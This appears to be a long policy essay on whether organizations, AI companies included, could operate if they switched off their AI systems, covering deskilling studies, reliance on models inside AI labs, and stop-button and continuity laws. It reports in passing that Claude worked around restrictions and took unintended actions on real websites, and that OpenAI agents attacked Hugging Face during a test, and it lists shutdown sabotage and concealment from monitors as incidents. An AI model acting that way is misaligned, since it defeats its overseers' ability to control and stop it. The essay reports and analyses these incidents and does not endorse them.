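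The Norwegian result is not precise enough to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The AI did help the less experienced doctors, but an average of about 17 months passed between their first phase and their last. They may have improved with ordinary experience during that time, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

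*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, covers three years at one hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes this result but notes that developers of the AI were on the research team.

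*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found large adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths, but the patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed in ways that the matching missed. If the letter is right, a hospital that switched this AI off would find more of the growths that matter most and could be better off overall.

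In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such losses of skill are. That seems right. The Polish study is a reason to check for deskilling, but not to assume that every department using AI has lost a fifth of its ability.

### What pilots forget

Airlines have had much longer to learn how automation affects skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience.

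The 16 pilots could still fly by hand. On arrival, without the autopilot or the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), they went off course in only one of 48 assignments and strayed from their altitude in five. Yet only two said they ever practiced with all of these aids switched off.

The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which follows a programmed route, and had them navigate by older radio equipment. Fifteen of them tuned it correctly, so they had not forgotten how it worked. But only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

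The researchers also created instrument faults and disabled the warnings that would normally identify them. When the altimeter gave false readings, every pilot said that something was wrong, but 12 still strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 came close enough to a stall to set off the alarm, and half of them did so at least four times.

Casner and colleagues think pilots keep these mental skills only if they actively follow what the automation is doing. About every two minutes during the flights, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots who reported more mind-wandering made more navigation errors. This is only a correlation among 16 people, and nobody had tested them before they began relying on automation, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. But the results agree with a 1971 experiment in which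 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their awareness of the aircraft's position had deteriorated.

This suggests that an organization that uses AI should include some difficult judgments in its drills. Staff may remember how to fill in the forms and still be unable to tell that a case is going wrong.

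Hand-flying skill can also fade without practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. This conflicts less than it seems to with the study by Casner and colleagues, which counted only large errors. *Flying the Needles* used average deviations, which also reflect small errors, so long-haul pilots may be out of practice without being dangerous.

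### Rules and permission to practice

Regulators try to preserve flying skills by limiting how long pilots can go without flying. According to Casner and colleagues, American pilots could stop for almost two years and still fly in good visibility without passengers, but for only six months and still fly by instruments, which is mentally harder. These limits do little to preserve the skills of a pilot who flies every week but leaves most of the work to the autopilot.

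Airlines rely partly on supervision and partly on voluntary practice. Standard procedures require crews to check the computer's work, for example by estimating for themselves when to begin the descent. Many airlines also let pilots turn the automation off occasionally. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the simulator study at least sometimes switched off the autopilot but kept the flight director, which still showed them where to steer. None practiced navigating by radio without the computer's route. When practice is voluntary, people apparently choose the easier kind, and the skills they neglect may be the ones that fade fastest.

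How well the practice works is uncertain. Among the 16 pilots, those who practiced hand-flying did not perform significantly better, but a benefit could easily go undetected in such a small group. Pilots whose airline training had included puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that this training covers only a few familiar failures. *Flying the Needles* gives stronger evidence that practice helps, but it compares pilots with different jobs and does not test a training program. It recommends giving long-haul crews extra training or more short-haul flights.

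### How the cost grows unnoticed

These studies followed people who had learned to do the work unaided. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies. Over a longer period, an organization also loses skill because trained people leave and their replacements learn the job only with AI.

Suppose everyone on a team of 20 can work without the AI on the day it arrives. Each year 15% of the staff leave and are replaced, veterans and newcomers are equally likely to go, and nobody teaches the newcomers the manual method. After five years, about 44% of the team (0.85⁵), or nine people, can work unaided, even if none of the veterans has forgotten anything. If a tenth of the remaining veterans also lose the skill each year, the share falls to 26%.

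The effect on switch-off cost can be estimated with the earlier example of a service worth $1 million a day that needs 60 days to install a replacement. Suppose the full team can do 80% of the work without the AI, and that this falls in proportion to the number of people who still have the skill:

| Years since the AI arrived | Able to work unaided | Cost of a 60-day stop | Able to work unaided if veterans also forget | Cost of a 60-day stop |
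|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $12 million | 100% | $12 million |
| 1 | 85% | $19 million | 77% | $23 million |
| 3 | 61% | $31 million | 45% | $39 million |
| 5 | 44% | $39 million | 26% | $47 million |
| 10 | 20% | $51 million | 7% | $57 million |

Throughout these ten years, the team has the same number of people, uses the AI for the same tasks and finishes the same amount of work, so its managers would see no change in ordinary reports. But if they compare costs, they should become much less willing to stop the AI. Suppose it might do $100 million of damage. In the first year, stopping it would make financial sense if the chance of that damage were at least 12%. After five years, the chance would have to be at least 39%, even without any forgetting.

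Real teams will differ from this one. New employees often leave sooner than established ones, which would preserve the skill for longer. But the veterans may be close to retirement, or may leave because the job has become dull. Bainbridge described monitoring a machine as one of the worst kinds of work, "very boring but very responsible". The nine remaining veterans could supervise and teach the others during a long stop, so output might fall less than the table implies. Once the last veteran has gone, the organization has to find teachers elsewhere, as Norsk Hydro did when its retired workers came back to help.

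### How much practice is enough

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators would have welcomed this; at one automated plant, managers had to be present at night to stop them from switching the process to manual. Where manual control is impractical, Bainbridge recommended simulators. A crude simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but only a realistic one can teach fast reactions. Casner and colleagues likewise advise frequent practice for mental skills and think computer-based simulators could provide it.

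Nobody has established how much practice without AI people need to keep their skills when they usually work with it. In the Polish study, doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the months after its introduction, far more than any hospital would schedule as practice. If the AI caused the drop in detection, working without it almost half the time did not prevent the drop. The Japanese hospital also examined about half its patients without AI, and detection there did not fall. So how people work when they use AI may matter as much as how often they work without it. A doctor using AI still practices searching if they search before looking at the AI's marks instead of waiting for them.

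Whether practice is worth its cost depends largely on how much people need. Suppose the team in the example works without AI for one full day a month, and this, along with teaching the newcomers, keeps everyone able to do the job. The team loses 20% of its output on those days, which comes to $12 million over five years. A 60-day stop at the end of the five years would then cost $12 million instead of $39 million. Leaving aside the cost of the teaching, the practice pays for itself only if the chance of such a stop is above 45%. If two hours a month were enough, the practice would cost $3 million and pay for itself if the chance were above 11%. An organization could also save money by keeping only part of the team in practice, provided those people could do the essential work.

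In medicine, having doctors practice without AI may mean worse care for some patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points. If that is the true benefit, then for every 100 patients examined in practice sessions without AI, doctors would miss all the adenomas in about eight patients in whom they would have found at least one with AI. The benefit may be smaller, since many studies of everyday practice find none, and the doctors who worked without AI in the trials may already have been performing worse than usual. Hospitals could avoid the problem by having doctors practice on recordings of past examinations.

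Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, to catch any decline in unaided skill. This is sensible but requires a lot of data. The Polish doctors performed an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the later period. At the old detection rate, a typical doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients, and at the new rate in about eight. A difference of two patients could easily be chance, so a small clinic might need years of records to tell whether one of its doctors was losing the skill.

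## Whether AI companies can stop using their own models

An AI company's own employees are the people most likely to discover that its model is dangerous, because they test it before anyone else can use it. They also use the company's models to write code, run experiments and monitor other AI systems. If they had to stop using the newest model, they would lose a tool that does much of their work just when they needed to investigate what was wrong with it.

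### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's prospectus for its stock-market listing, cited in Ducellier (2026), *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company based this estimate on ratings by its own models.

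Anthropic and Google DeepMind may work in similar ways, although their figures seem to conflict. In DeepMind's figures from October, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). But AI also wrote most of DeepMind's production code. If an engineer explains what is wrong with the AI's first attempt and the AI then rewrites it, the code would probably count toward both Anthropic's 90% and DeepMind's 88%.

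OpenAI researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, so they keep the authority to stop a model, however much they would lose by stopping it.

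Outsiders have little chance to check any of this. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warned that evidence about the automation of AI research came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies.

### From use to dependence

A company whose AI writes 90% of its code would lose less than 90% of its output without it, because engineers would write the most important code themselves and do without much of the rest. One guess, in a 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog, is that even at a 90% share, AI would make engineers less than twice as productive, since it lets people easily produce a lot of code of very little value. A comment on the same blog adds that the share of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes which work a company does. For example, engineers may now ask for ten charts that nobody would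 have drawn by hand, and would hardly miss nine of them if they lost the AI.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up the work are more useful. If an AI had doubled people's speed, and they could return to their pace before AI, losing it would halve their output, and f in the formula for switch-off cost would be 0.5.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized METR's November assessment of Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Without AI, Anthropic would keep nearly 75% of its current pace if AI accounts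 for just over half of the acceleration, and 50% if AI accounts for all of it.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions a much higher estimate. These are the values of f that the different estimates imply:

| Estimate | Share of output left without AI |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind reports no significant speed-up in its AI progress | Nearly 100% |
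| Anthropic's research is less than twice as fast with AI | More than 50% |
| METR finds progress twice as fast, mostly because of AI | 50% to 75% |
| Employees are four times as productive with AI | 25% |

The last row is harder to compare with the others because it concerns what employees get done, while progress also depends on computing power. The Redwood post estimates that making employees' work five times as fast would only double the pace of AI progress. On that estimate, employees who lost the AI would get a fifth as much done, but the company would still advance at half its current pace. The METR figure is also very uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

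All of these values may be too high, because people might not return to their earlier pace. Engineers would have to maintain a lot of code that they did not write and may never have read carefully. New employees may never have done the job without AI. As researchers let AI make more of the decisions about what to try next, they also risk losing the kind of mental skill that pilots found harder to keep than hand-flying. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude matched a human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

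The best way to measure dependence would be to take the model away from some teams for a few weeks and compare their output with that of similar teams that kept it. Anthropic instead proposes to track how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests other metrics, such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems try to subvert controls. These metrics would help people follow the automation of research, but records of how a team spends its time don't measure how much it could do without AI.

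An AI company could run the comparison more easily than METR could run its trial, because an employer can decide who does which task. In METR's trial, many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. Anthropic may already have some of the data. The June order against Fable 5 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so if its engineers lost the model for those 19 days, the company could compare the work they finished then with the work they finished in the weeks before and after. Outsiders could help with the analysis. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models.

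### Older models and monitoring

Unlike its customers, an AI company can keep its earlier models and run them on computers it controls, so it can replace a suspect model without waiting for a supplier. The older model might be running within a few hours. If the newest model is only a few months ahead of the previous one, the company loses those months of improvement but keeps most of the help it had.

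Switching to an older model works only if that model is safe. A fault from an unusual piece of training data may affect a single version, but one from the company's usual training methods may affect every recent model. Engineers might also distrust an older model's evaluation of a newer one if both had learned to cheat in the same way. They could use an even older model that is too weak to do much harm, but it would also do less of the work. Another company's model might have different faults, but using it would mean letting a competitor's system read confidential code.

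How long an AI company can do without AI research tools depends on which of its services are essential. Research is important to the company, but if it stopped for a month, nobody outside would be in immediate danger. But the company must still protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves who may use AI, and watch any agents that are still running. An AI company meets the definition of organizational shutdownability if it can keep up its security, monitoring and service to customers, even if its research nearly stops.

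A company that turns off some of its AI agents needs less monitoring. Suppose agents make 6,000 changes to a company's code each day, a second AI checks them all, and a person can check 40 a day. If engineers stopped trusting the second AI, they would need 150 reviewers to replace it, or they could cut the agents' work to 800 changes a day and need only 20. They would have to make that cut before turning off the second AI, or the agents would be working unmonitored. Cutting the agents' work would not reduce attacks from outside, so the security team needs a fallback more urgently than the researchers do.

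### What Anthropic held back in late 2026

Anthropic took several steps that look like partial stops. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Like the behavior of OpenAI's agents in July, this is evidence of a problem with the models' disposition, but not of a refusal to shut down. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

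On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced further steps in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company had delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, for its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei attributed the delay to a higher safety standard, not to any incident. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model, one of its most capable, for research into making models more capable. The essay also disclosed two earlier restrictions, on the release of new models and on staff use of one of them.

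| What Anthropic did | What it gave up | What kept running |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended live internet access for internal evaluations | Realistic tests on the open internet | Other evaluations and ordinary use of the models |
| Delayed pretraining from November to January | At least six weeks on its next model | Current models and smaller research projects |
| Began a trial of the 14-day wait | Two weeks of the newest model's help with capabilities research | Capabilities research with older models |
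| Paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved | Early sales of those models | Sales of existing models |
| Limited staff use of one frontier model during further testing | Some of that model's help | Work with other models |

Apart from internet access, Anthropic mostly held back things that people had not yet started to use. Its engineers could not have come to rely on a model that did not exist, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the current models remained available. These steps show that Anthropic will sometimes accept slower progress for safety, but they give little evidence about whether it could take away a model that its staff already used every day.

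Reassigning staff may have set Anthropic back more than any single delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Investors did not seem alarmed, as the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But one morning's price is weak evidence, especially after a weekend of rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

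The six-week training delay may have had little effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although the group thought its model slightly understated the effect. The estimate is low largely because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the model they start training in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

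The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same forecast, provided Anthropic keeps to it as AI takes over more of AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law setting the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland projects that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The projected delays are all medians from very wide ranges.

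A waiting period before researchers may use a new model slows their work only as much as the model would have sped it up, so it is also a convenient test of how much they depend on the model. If a team gets almost as much done in the 14 days before it may use a new model as in the 14 days after, it could probably stop using the model without much trouble. The test would not show how the team would manage without any AI, because the team can use older models throughout.

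*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecast of two to three days if Amodei was thinking mainly of Anthropic's market position, since a product released six weeks late loses six weeks of sales. A reader of the post suggested a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway, in which case it gave up much less than six weeks.

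### What the safety frameworks promise

The leading AI companies publish frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities. A promise not to train or release a model is easier to keep than a promise to withdraw one from the company's own staff, who may have used it for months.

Anthropic has weakened even its pledge to halt progress on new models if they outpaced its safety measures. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the change came in the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026), the new policy essentially lets the company release models it has classified as dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones.

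Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote partly to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. The framework covers sabotage by AI, loss of control, the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. A response to an incident could well include taking a model away from employees, but Anthropic's summary of the framework in its *Voluntary commitments* mentions no commitment to do this and no rehearsal of it. OpenAI's statement that people decide whether to pause a system likewise covers who has the authority, but not how its researchers would work without the system.

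Amodei's proposals for legislation, as quoted by Lifland, go further by having companies assess the risks each time they begin using a new frontier model internally and by letting the government block such use. Both measures would be most useful before employees start to rely on the model. For a model already in use, a company would also need to decide which older model to go back to, who can order the change, and which work to drop if every recent model is suspect.

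An AI company could rehearse giving up its current models with modest disruption. For one weekend, engineers could work with the previous year's model while the security team worked with none. Managers would learn whether the older model still ran with the company's current software, and whether anyone could investigate an alarm without AI. A weekend is too short to show how research would be affected, but research is the work the company can most safely interrupt.

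### Falling behind competitors

Anthropic could probably survive the direct cost of a long stop. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If it withdrew every model from customers and staff for 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension, it would lose about $3.5 billion in revenue. It had $131 billion on hand in October, though it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. If it stopped using a model itself but kept selling it, most of this revenue would continue.

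Losing ground to competitors could cost much more. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. A company that believes this will find it very hard to stop using its models for research, even if its engineers could manage without them. The formula for switch-off cost omits much of this loss, because customers who move to a competitor may never return.

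The pressure is unlikely to come mainly from shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated public purpose. A company owned by its founders also holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so the founders can accept a loss they think is worthwhile. But Anthropic's strategy assumes that it can influence other companies most when it is ahead of them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that, by Amodei's own account, Anthropic could still set an example from second place, though with less force. If that is right, Anthropic has less to lose by stopping than it tends to assume.

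A coordinated pause would reduce the business a company loses to rivals. Suppose a two-month stop would cost a company $4 billion in delayed work and $16 billion in business lost to rivals, and that the model might do $100 billion of damage. If the company stops alone, stopping makes financial sense only if the chance of that damage is at least 20%. If its rivals stop too, it avoids the $16 billion loss and the threshold falls to 4%. Anthropic has endorsed a similar idea. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company thinks the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI.

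Each company would have to trust that the others were not secretly continuing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log how they use their computing power and let auditors check. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while 51% serves customers. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. An international agreement would be harder to reach. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

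Even a well-enforced pause on training new models would leave much of the companies' dependence in place. Engineers could keep using current models for coding and security, so they would be no better prepared to lose them. A general pause also would not help much when one company finds a fault in its own model, because its rivals would have no obvious reason to stop using theirs. A rule requiring every company to withdraw any model with such a fault would still deprive the first company of its model, but it would prevent a competitor whose model had the same fault from gaining by ignoring it.

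## Rules that require operation without the AI

AI companies have promised little about how they would work without their own models, and few laws require other organizations to prepare to work without AI. AI laws that deal with stopping a system usually require a control that halts it or give someone the power to order a halt. The clearest rules on maintaining services when a system fails come from financial regulation, and they cover technology in general.

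### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that assess whether people can repay a loan. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state".

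The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build in the stop button. The deployer, the organization that uses the system, chooses who can press it. Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, a deployer must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Regulators can have a system withdrawn or recalled, but Perez points out that the Act gives them no power over the button.

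The Act does not define a safe state. A loan-scoring system that has stopped producing scores is presumably in one, even if the bank no longer employs anyone who can assess a borrower. Article 15(4) comes closest to addressing the bank's problem. Under it, redundancy may make a system more robust and may include backup plans, but nobody is required to have one.

The button is not yet compulsory because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for standalone systems such as loan scoring, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products.

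### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give a public authority the power that EU regulators lack. Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would cover companies that give others access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Each company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down.

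The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take such steps after finding that a serious incident had occurred. The bill's list of incidents includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI's concealment of its actions from monitors, loss of control, and unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

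Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is about 11% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter, so the penalty alone might not be enough to make a company of that size comply. But the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

The bill might not have covered the attack that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill exempts incidents in structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test, and the company had not released the model.

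The bill also leaves users of a model largely responsible for their own preparations. The Secretary would have to consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move "an operation dependent on such technology" to a backup system or an earlier version. Neither provision guarantees that a backup exists. Even if the Secretary required one, the duty would fall on the AI company, which can maintain an older model but can't ensure that a hospital's nurses stay practiced at working without AI. The company would have to notify users as soon as practicable after an order, but by then it would be too late for them to train anyone.

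In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that a Republican senator was planning a similar measure, but that senators in both parties expected no AI legislation to advance.

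### Seven binding requirements

To find out how common stop requirements are, Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding one:

| Law | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems must have a stop control, and deployers must suspend risky use |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Heads of central agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people |
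| South Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister can order a company to end a violation of its safety duties |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can require a suspension |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Providers must stop generating illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Providers must limit or stop a service if they discover a major security threat |
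| California's AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke a customer's license if the customer has disabled the labeling of AI content |

Perez finds that only the EU and Vietnamese laws and the older South Korean one provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others cut off a service or one customer's use of it. California's law, for example, leaves the same system running for every other customer.

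Seven out of forty is misleadingly low because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which cover one narrow subject and contain no stop requirement. Without them, it would be seven out of 27. Perez also left out laws that regulate existing activities in which people now use AI, including the financial rules that bear most directly on working without AI.

### What financial firms must already do

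The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, explains that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information technology under DORA. The firm must therefore manage the risk that the system fails, report serious incidents, test its systems and supervise its suppliers. For suppliers that support critical or important functions, DORA also requires an exit plan for moving the work to another supplier or bringing it back in-house.

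The United Kingdom's rules start from the services customers receive. A firm must identify its important business services, such as making payments, and set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the most disruption it could tolerate. It must then list the people and systems behind each service and show that it could stay within the limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. If a bank has decided that payments may stop for at most 24 hours, it must be able to restore them within 24 hours of losing the AI that screens them, but the rules do not prescribe how.

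This is close to a legal duty of organizational shutdownability, but a firm that cannot work without AI can still meet it. A bank that could switch to a second supplier's model in six hours would stay within its limit even if nobody on its staff could screen a payment by hand. Firms also have a lot of freedom in choosing scenarios, and a plan for a one-day outage may be no use in a stop as long as the Fable 5 suspension.

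Perez writes that no existing continuity rule or AI law requires an organization to be able to deliver a service without AI, citing American rules on health data, the power grid and banking. DORA and the British regime don't explicitly require this either. In practice, though, the British rules can require it of a firm that has no second supplier and includes the loss of its AI among its scenarios.

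Continuity rules could also make people more reluctant to stop an AI. Suppose that in 2028 a European bank has reason to think its loan-scoring system treats some applicants unlawfully. The AI Act would require the bank to suspend the system, while DORA would require it to keep its critical functions running. If lending is a critical function and the bank has no fallback, it cannot comply with both, which gives its managers an incentive to decide that the evidence is not yet strong enough to justify suspending the system.

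### What Montana removed

The original version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), or SB 212, would have required the operator of any critical infrastructure controlled by an AI to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The operator would also have had to test a fallback plan and review it every year, to ensure that operations could continue "without the use of the artificial intelligence system".

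Neither duty became law. The bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, requested an amendment that replaced "shutdown capabilities" in the title with "a risk management policy". Under the text the Montana Legislature passed, an operator only has to write a reasonable policy that considers a recognized framework for managing AI risk. It can do this after it starts using the AI, and a plan already prepared under federal requirements is enough. It does not have to test the policy or include a fallback. The law also covers fewer systems, because the AI must make, or be a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define.

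Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) records that the governor signed this law on April 16, but still lists it as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", which could easily give readers the wrong impression.

The amendment may also make it harder for Montana's agencies and cities to require a fallback themselves. The Act's main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing to those narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down an AI and return infrastructure to human control as an example of such an interest. The enacted version replaces only this example, substituting the development of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so an agency could still argue that a tested fallback qualifies, but without the legislature's explicit support.

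Montana's law is not among Perez's forty. As enacted, it is consistent with Perez's statement, but the original bill would have been a clear exception.

### Shelby's method applied to a bank

Shelby argues that a firm may have no way to operate without an AI even when the AI is accurate, fair and well documented. Often one department checks the model for bias and errors while another plans for outages. The two seldom share records, and the second may not know that the model exists. Shelby's five-step method adds AI to the outage plans.

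Suppose a bank's software flags 12,000 payments a day as possible fraud. An AI decides whether to release or block each one, and the bank holds the customer's money until then. The bank still employs 40 trained reviewers, who check samples of the AI's decisions.

The bank first *maps the dependencies* by listing every AI component in each important service, including those inside products it has bought, because teams often add AI without telling the people who keep the list. Here it finds the model that makes the decisions and a tool that summarizes each customer's history for the reviewers. Both run on the same supplier's model.

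The bank then *ranks each component* by how critical it is and how easily the bank could do without it. Shelby calls a component "substitutable" if another model could take over with acceptable effort and time, "degradable" if the firm could fall back on a reduced or manual service within its impact tolerance, and "irreducible" if it has no workable fallback. Testing another supplier's model would take ten days. The reviewers can each settle 60 payments a day, or 2,400 together, a fifth of the total. The deciding model is therefore critical and, for now, irreducible. Shelby calls this combination the danger zone and wants the board to know about it.

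This ranking already depends on the third step, *setting tolerances*. The bank decides that no customer should wait more than two days. Shelby also recommends a limit on errors, because an AI can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse. Every day the bank tests the AI on 200 old payments for which the bank knows the right answers, and it treats the AI as having failed if more than ten answers are wrong. The limit also helps people decide when to switch the AI off, since they agreed on it before there was a particular stop to argue about.

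The fourth step is to *resource and test the fallback*. Reviewing every flagged payment by hand would take 200 people. The bank decides to release flagged payments under $100 without review during a stop. These make up 70% of flagged payments, leaving 3,600 a day, which 60 reviewers could handle. If 2% of the small payments are fraudulent and average $50, the bank would lose $8,400 a day.

With only its 40 reviewers, the bank would fall two days behind after four days. It therefore trains 20 employees from other departments and plans to call them in by then. In a drill without either AI tool, however, the reviewers have to look up each customer's history themselves and settle only 45 payments a day:

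| | Plan: 60 payments per reviewer per day | Drill: 45 payments per reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers needed for every flagged payment | 200 | 267 |
| Reviewers needed if small payments go through | 60 | 80 |
| Time until 40 reviewers are two days behind | 4 days | 2 days |

The bank needs twice as many extra reviewers as it had planned, and it needs them in half the time. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has closed down the manual process or let it decay, and argues that a written fallback is worthless unless the firm has staffed it. The bank's original plan would have failed, though it was not entirely fictional. Once the bank can have 40 extra people ready by the second day, the AI becomes degradable, and the bank's main task is to keep rehearsing the fallback.

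The last step, *managing reliance on one provider*, is to add up everything that would stop at the same time. Suppose the bank's customer chat also runs on this supplier's model, and the fallback for the chat is the call center. If half of the extra payment reviewers come from the call center, both fallbacks need the same people. Each plan could pass its own drill but still fail when the supplier's service goes down.

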